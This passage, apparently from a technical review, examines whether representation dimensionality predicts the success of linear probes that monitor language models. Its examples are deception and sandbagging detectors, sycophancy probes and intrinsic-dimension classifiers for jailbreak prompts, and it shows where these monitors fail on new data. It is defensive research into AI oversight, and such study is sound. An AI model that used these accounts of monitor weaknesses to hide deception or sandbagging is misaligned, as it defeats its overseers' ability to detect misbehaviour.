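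The comparison does not isolate width, because wider models usually have more parameters and often better training. A small model may not have learned the concept. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports a similar trend for probes that separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The probes succeeded on 9 of 67 datasets in Pythia-14M and on 63 in Qwen3-14B, and parameter count was the best predictor of success across 25 models.

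Results from another set of probes fit a threshold in width less well. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers in 11 models, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The AUROC was 0.91 for Qwen2-1.5B, which has 1,536 units per layer, and 0.92 for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096. It was 0.84 for GPT-2 Large, an older model with 1,280 units. The main gap is between the GPT-2 models and the newer ones. But all the models with under a billion parameters were GPT-2 base models, while the others had been tuned to follow instructions, so Cho and colleagues can't separate the effect of scale from that of instruction tuning.

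Probes' higher accuracy in larger models may also not carry over to new data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes probes that estimate how well a writer knows a language. They were generally more accurate in larger models but lost accuracy on out-of-distribution texts, apparently because they had learned to rely on clues such as the topic.

People can misuse the same linear structure to bypass a model's safety training, so Teo and colleagues also tested compression as a protection. They modified versions of Llama 2, Gemma 1.1 and Qwen2 with about 7 billion parameters. One method inserted a bottleneck after an early layer, which in Llama 2 compressed each token's 4,096 activations into 2,048 numbers and then expanded them again. The other applied a random projection to the vectors that one attention head in each layer uses to compare tokens.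 After fine-tuning the modified models, they trained probes on the last layer to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. These probes were less accurate than probes on the original models, though only slightly in Qwen2.

Lower dimensionality may not have caused the drop. The original models did not have the extra fine-tuning, which could have lowered probe accuracy by itself. Teo and colleagues also did not measure the participation ratio or effective rank of the representations they probed. The random projection leaves the width of those representations unchanged, and the layers after the bottleneck can spread activations over more directions again. The results also do not fit a threshold of 2,000 dimensions, since Qwen2's probes lost less accuracy than Llama 2's despite a narrower bottleneck (1,792 dimensions against 2,048). The random projection also harmed more than probe accuracy, cutting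 Llama 2's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 24.3 to 1.9 per cent.

### A bound on what a probe can fit

Teo and colleagues support their argument with a bound on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels. For $N$ representations $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and random signs $\sigma_i$, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, the complexity of linear probes is

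$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\max_{\lVert w \rVert \le L} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i\, (w \cdot x_i)\right],$$

where $L$ is the greatest length allowed for the weight vector $w$. If the activations follow a normal distribution and the layer has $D$ units, this is at most about $L\sqrt{D/N}$. A narrower layer has a lower bound, from which Teo and colleagues infer that a linear classifier should perform worse on it.

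A lower Rademacher complexity does not imply that a probe will fail. Learning theory uses this quantity to limit how much worse a classifier can do on new data than on its training data, so a lower value normally gives a better guarantee. The bound on it also falls as the number of examples grows. Halving the width from 4,096 to 2,048 lowers the bound by the same factor as doubling the number of training prompts, and nobody expects more training prompts to make a probe fail. A probe can also separate two classes perfectly in a one-dimensional representation if they are far apart along that dimension.

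The bound does not depend on effective dimensionality either. The more general theorem behind it gives a limit of $L\lVert X \rVert_F / N$, where $\lVert X \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared activations. For activations with a mean of zero, this equals $L\sqrt{V/N}$, where $V$ is the total variance. Width enters the bound only through the assumption that every unit contributes about the same variance. Suppose one layer has a variance of 100 along a single direction and another has a variance of 1 along each of 100 directions. Their participation ratios are 1 and 100, but they have the same total variance and therefore the same bound. Adding units that are always zero would double the width of either layer without changing the bound.

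### Measured dimensionality and probe accuracy

Cho and colleagues measured dimensionality using Levina and Bickel's nearest-neighbour estimator with 5 to 20 neighbours. Lower local dimension was associated with a higher AUROC for their correctness probes (correlation −0.43), so dimensionality accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in AUROC.

Cho and colleagues presumably computed this correlation over many layers from each of the 11 models, because a correlation of −0.43 across only 11 points would have a p-value of about 0.19, and they report one below 0.001. If so, depth could explain the result. Local dimension fell from 20–55 in the early layers to 8–12 at the layers where probes worked best. Early layers have done little processing of the text, so a probe would do badly there whatever their dimensionality.

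Depth mattered far more than the number of directions given to the probe. With five directions, the AUROC in one model ranged from 0.52 at the first layer to 0.92 at the best. At the best layer, going from one direction to five raised the AUROC only from 0.86 to 0.92. The study by Cho and colleagues comes closer than the others here to relating measured dimensionality to a monitor's success across many models, but it did not hold model size, training or depth constant.

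Probes can also keep working when a global measure of dimensionality collapses. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that probes could identify a word's grammatical form, such as its tense, throughout the layers of the models it covers. In some of those models, a measure of dimensionality based on principal components dropped sharply in the middle layers, where a few activations were unusually large.

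A calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose 1,000 directions each have a variance of 1, so the participation ratio is 1,000. Adding one direction with a variance of 10,000 lowers the ratio to 1.2. The original 1,000 directions still contain the same information, and a probe can give the new direction a weight of zero.

### Predicting where a probe will work

A linear probe can detect a concept poorly even when the representation has room for it, because the probe may be too simple. Suppose a prompt is harmful only when two activations have the same sign. No weighted sum of the two can detect this reliably, but their product can. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) added products of activations to linear probes for harmful prompts and tested them on four language models with up to 30 billion parameters. For some models and categories of harm, accuracy was up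 to 10 per cent higher than with a linear probe, although both probes used the same representations, with the same dimensionality.

Another weakness of dimensionality as a predictor of probe success is that it gives one figure for a set of activations, whatever property the monitor is meant to detect. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) tried a predictor that depends on the property. They studied two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that had to move through a grid to reach a goal. The models reasoned in writing before each step, and the researchers used probes to try to predict the next move from the activations at a given token.

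The predictor uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in a middle layer affects the last layer on average. The lens uses this estimate to convert a middle-layer activation into probabilities for words. Dimofte and colleagues added up the probabilities of direction words, such as "left" and "up", and called the logarithm of this total the signal's loudness. Computing loudness doesn't require labels or a trained probe.

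In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on random tokens predicted the next move with 75.1 per cent accuracy at the 20 loudest tokens of each chain of reasoning and 65.5 per cent at random tokens. Guessing would give 25 per cent. Accuracy still rose with loudness after the researchers excluded direction words and their neighbours, so the probe was not just recognizing words in the text. The loudness of words about the grid's contents did not predict the direction probe's accuracy.

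Loudness was less useful for choosing a layer. Selecting by loudness gave layer 15 of GPT-OSS-20B, where probes reached 80.0 per cent accuracy on loud tokens, compared with 81.8 per cent at the best layer. Dimofte and colleagues acknowledge that this is no clear improvement on choosing a middle layer. They also tested only one environment, and their results for a second signal, the contents of the grid, were inconclusive because linear probes could hardly decode it anywhere. Still, the accuracy of one probe at one layer varied by about 10 percentage points with the choice of tokens, which a single dimensionality figure for the layer could not have predicted.

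### When fewer directions help a probe

Language models are pretrained on plentiful text, but few labelled examples of deception exist. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) works out when this imbalance favours a small representation. In its model, a learner finds the principal components of unlabelled data, keeps the top $m$, and fits a linear regression on them using $n$ labelled examples.

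Keeping fewer components risks discarding part of the signal, but keeping more makes the fit noisier. When $m$ is smaller than $n$, the error from noise is proportional to

$$\frac{m}{n - m}.$$

With 200 labelled examples, this factor is about 0.05 for 10 components, 1 for 100 and 19 for 190. When $m$ is larger than $n$, the factor becomes $n/(m-n)$, or about 0.05 for 4,096 components. But 200 examples can determine the weights in only 200 of those 4,096 directions. If the signal were equally likely to lie in any direction, the fit would recover on average about 5 per cent of its squared length.

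The best number of components therefore depends on how much labelled and unlabelled data is available. If unlabelled data are abundant and labels are scarce, the strongest compression is best, provided that the task depends on the high-variance components. If unlabelled data are limited, the components are unreliable and it is safer to keep more of them. Njaradi and colleagues found similar patterns when they probed pretrained language models. It is uncertain whether detecting deception depends on the high-variance components. Li and colleagues found that deleting the highest-variance directions barely changed how well models answered science questions, so variance is not a dependable guide to usefulness.

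Cho and colleagues instead used partial least squares, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most with the label. In all 11 models, the AUROC peaked with between two and eight of these directions. For GPT-2, it fell from 0.758 with three directions to 0.621 with 32. A simple classifier that compares an answer's distance from the average correct answer with its distance from the average incorrect one also did well in such a subspace. On GPT-2, it reached 90 per cent of its full-data AUROC with only 25 labelled examples.

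However, a probe on the whole representation of GPT-2 scored 0.80, higher than a probe on any of the small subspaces, and the whole representation also did better in most of the models. The scores probably fell between three directions and 32 because some directions were fitted to noise in a limited set of labels. The researchers penalized large weights in their probes, which may control that noise well enough in the full representation. For familiar data, then, restricting a probe to a few directions mainly reduces the number of labels it needs, and may make it somewhat less accurate.

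Choosing the right directions mattered much more when the questions changed. Cho and colleagues trained five-direction probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other collections of questions and claims. Each model's average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66. Training on several datasets together raised it to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models they tested. Both sets of probes used five directions, so the gain did not come from changing the number of dimensions.

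### Deception probes on unfamiliar data

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, examined which directions carry over to new kinds of deception. They trained probes on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using role-play scenarios in which the model may deceive someone, and tested them on three other datasets. In two, a model acting as a trader has used inside information and either reports to its manager (Insider Trading Report) or answers a direct question about the trade (Insider Trading Confirm). In the third, Sandbagging, a model deliberately does badly on a test.

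A probe on the full representation had an AUROC of 0.874 on Insider Trading Confirm, but only 0.706 on Insider Trading Report and 0.606 on Sandbagging. When Yoo and Skapars trained new probes on the target datasets, using only the top 100 principal components of the role-playing activations, the AUROC was between 0.869 and 0.950. The information was therefore present, but the original probe had relied on directions that did not generalize.

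They then ran a greedy search for better directions among these 100 components, starting with none and repeatedly adding the component that most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the target dataset. The probe's weights still came only from the role-playing data. The search selected between 8 and 15 components on average, depending on the dataset. Because the search uses target labels, its results are an upper limit on what a developer could expect when facing an unknown kind of deception.

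A second method used no target data. For each component, Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the eight role-playing examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described how the two groups differed and rated how well that difference should carry over to other situations. Yoo and Skapars ran this process twice and kept the 19 components that received the highest rating given in both runs.

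| Directions available to the probe | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full representation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The descriptions closed 78 per cent of the gap to the greedy search on Insider Trading Report but only 25 per cent on Sandbagging. On Insider Trading Confirm, the original probe was already so good that the comparison is not very informative.

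In the most informative control, Yoo and Skapars gave other probes the same number of components but chose those with the most variance. On the two harder datasets, these probes did much worse than the ones with selected components. Ranking components by the weights of the original probe did not help either, which makes sense if that probe relied on features peculiar to role-playing. The improvement therefore came from which directions the probe used. However, the study covers only one model, one layer and one training dataset, and nobody has tested whether the model uses the selected directions when it deceives.

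In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) chose directions before looking at the datasets they wanted to monitor. They asked Llama-3.2-3B to answer the same questions in 16 roles. Eight roles were deceptive (such as a spin doctor), seven were honest (such as a fact checker), and one was the default assistant. They averaged each role's activations at layer 14, subtracted the overall mean, and took the principal components of the 16 averages. The first component cleanly separated the deceptive roles from the honest ones. They built a similar set of directions for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, from 11 roles.

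They trained a probe on each of five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, representing each response only by its positions along the top three role components. They then tested each probe on its own dataset and on others. The three-component probes did better than probes on the raw activations for most pairs of different datasets. Some did worse when the training and test examples came from the same dataset, presumably because the discarded directions contained clues that were useful only there. Combining the deceptive and sycophantic roles also improved transfer between the two behaviours, most of all where the raw-activation probes had transferred poorly.

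The results were similar in a larger, 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But the paper reports the gains as grids of individual comparisons, without an average in the main text, and many of them are noisy. All five sycophancy test sets contain 40 examples or fewer, and at that size an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.08. Skapars worked on both studies and both used Llama models, so a test by other researchers on another family of models would add more evidence than another Llama result.

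Neither study measured whether a model with lower-dimensional representations is easier to monitor. Both discarded directions from representations the model had already computed, which left the model's own dimensionality unchanged.

### The dimensionality of a single prompt

Dimensionality might itself still be a useful signal. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) treated the tokens of one prompt as a cloud of points and estimated its local intrinsic dimension at every layer. Their main estimator compares each token's distances to its second- and fourth-nearest neighbours.

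They first analysed 2,244 texts, each cut to 1,024 tokens. In Llama 3 8B, the average dimension peaked in the early to middle layers. Shuffling the tokens raised the peak, and shuffling in smaller blocks, which breaks up more of the meaning, raised it further. In a separate experiment, replacing just 10 per cent of the words with random ones noticeably raised the dimension, even though the remaining words stayed in order.

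Whether shuffling raises or lowers the dimension depends on which points make up the cloud. Earlier work used only the last token of each of many prompts and found that shuffling lowered the dimension. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that the tokens within a coherent text form a compact cloud because they share a subject, whereas the last tokens of unrelated texts vary with all the differences between those texts.

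Prompts with a higher dimension were also harder for the model to predict. Average surprisal, the model's cross-entropy over the tokens of a prompt, correlated positively with dimension in all four models tested: Llama 3, Mistral, Pythia and OPT, each with about 7 billion parameters. For OPT, the rank correlation was about 0.7.

To explain the link, the researchers consider a toy case in which $D$ tokens could come next and every way of dividing the probability among them is equally likely. The average entropy of the prediction is then

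$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{D}.$$

Going from 10 possible tokens to 20 raises the expected entropy of the next-token distribution from 1.93 to 2.60 nats. So in this calculation, scores that vary in more directions go with greater uncertainty about the next token. Real scores do not follow the distribution assumed here, so the calculation only shows that such a link is plausible.

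Viswanathan and colleagues then used the dimension to detect malicious prompts before the model replied. They computed it at every layer of Llama 3 and trained a linear classifier on the resulting values. They used three datasets, each with 3,000 malicious and 3,000 benign prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens. One baseline was the same kind of classifier trained on entropy, which is the uncertainty of the next-token prediction decoded from each layer's activations. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two language models trained as safety filters, were also baselines. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

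| Dataset | ShieldGemma | Llama Guard | Entropy by layer | Dimension by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 58 | 64 | 96 | 94 |
| Jailbreak | 52 | 53 | 65 | 92 |
| Attack | 67 | 80 | 98 | 90 |

The dimension classifier beat both safety filters by a wide margin, but the comparison favoured it. It was trained on about 4,800 prompts from the same dataset as its test prompts, while the filters had no such training and may use a different definition of harm. Entropy is the fairer baseline, and it outperformed dimension on two of the three datasets.

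The result for Jailbreak, the only dataset on which dimension was more accurate than entropy, is doubtful. The paper's text gives entropy's accuracy as 90 to 95 per cent, but its table gives 65 per cent. In a separate test on slightly shorter Jailbreak prompts, of 400 to 500 tokens, entropy reached 98 per cent and dimension 68 per cent, nearly the reverse of the main result. If the table accidentally swaps the figures for entropy and dimension, entropy was more accurate on all three datasets.

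The Attack dataset has a different problem, which is that its malicious prompts come from a collection of jailbreaks while its benign examples come from the Pile, a general collection of text. A classifier could score well by distinguishing chatbot instructions from ordinary documents, without detecting anything malicious. Testing on other datasets would expose some of these shortcuts. Viswanathan and colleagues ran such tests and report that classifiers trained on Malicious or Attack transferred best.

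The method also works less well on short inputs, because a small number of tokens gives a poor estimate of dimension. With only 100 to 200 tokens, accuracy was 79 per cent on Malicious and 60 per cent on Jailbreak, and many real requests are even shorter. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary linear probe on the activations, the obvious alternative for anyone with access to a model's internals. Without it, it is unclear whether dimension adds anything to what a standard monitor would detect.

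### Local dimension and untruthful answers

Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, found that a model's representations of correct answers have a lower local dimension than those of untruthful ones. Human-written answers had a lower dimension than untruthful model outputs at every position in the text, with a sharp drop near the end. A detector could therefore flag answers with an unusually high dimension, without learning a separate direction for truth on each task.

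Cho and colleagues used this kind of measure to tell correct from incorrect answers on TruthfulQA. Its AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.58, on average about 0.34 lower than that of their method based on labelled answers. A related score, calculated from the singular values of the activations for all the tokens in a text, had an AUROC of at most 0.53 on GPT-2 Large.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Yin and colleagues, who studied answers that models had generated themselves. Cho and colleagues gave the models ready-made correct and incorrect answers. If a high dimension mainly reflects a model's uncertainty, it may show up when the model is guessing but not when it processes a mistake it didn't make. TruthfulQA is also a hard test for any signal of uncertainty, since it targets misconceptions that models tend to repeat with high confidence. Entropy and similar measures of the models'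 outputs did little better than chance on it, while probes with access to labels reached 0.80 or more.

A detector based on dimension would also need a new threshold whenever the developer retrained the model. Yin and colleagues found that local dimension tends to rise during instruction tuning, and Li and colleagues found that effective rank rose in a model during supervised fine-tuning. A detector that kept its old threshold could flag truthful answers after tuning, even if the model had become no less truthful.
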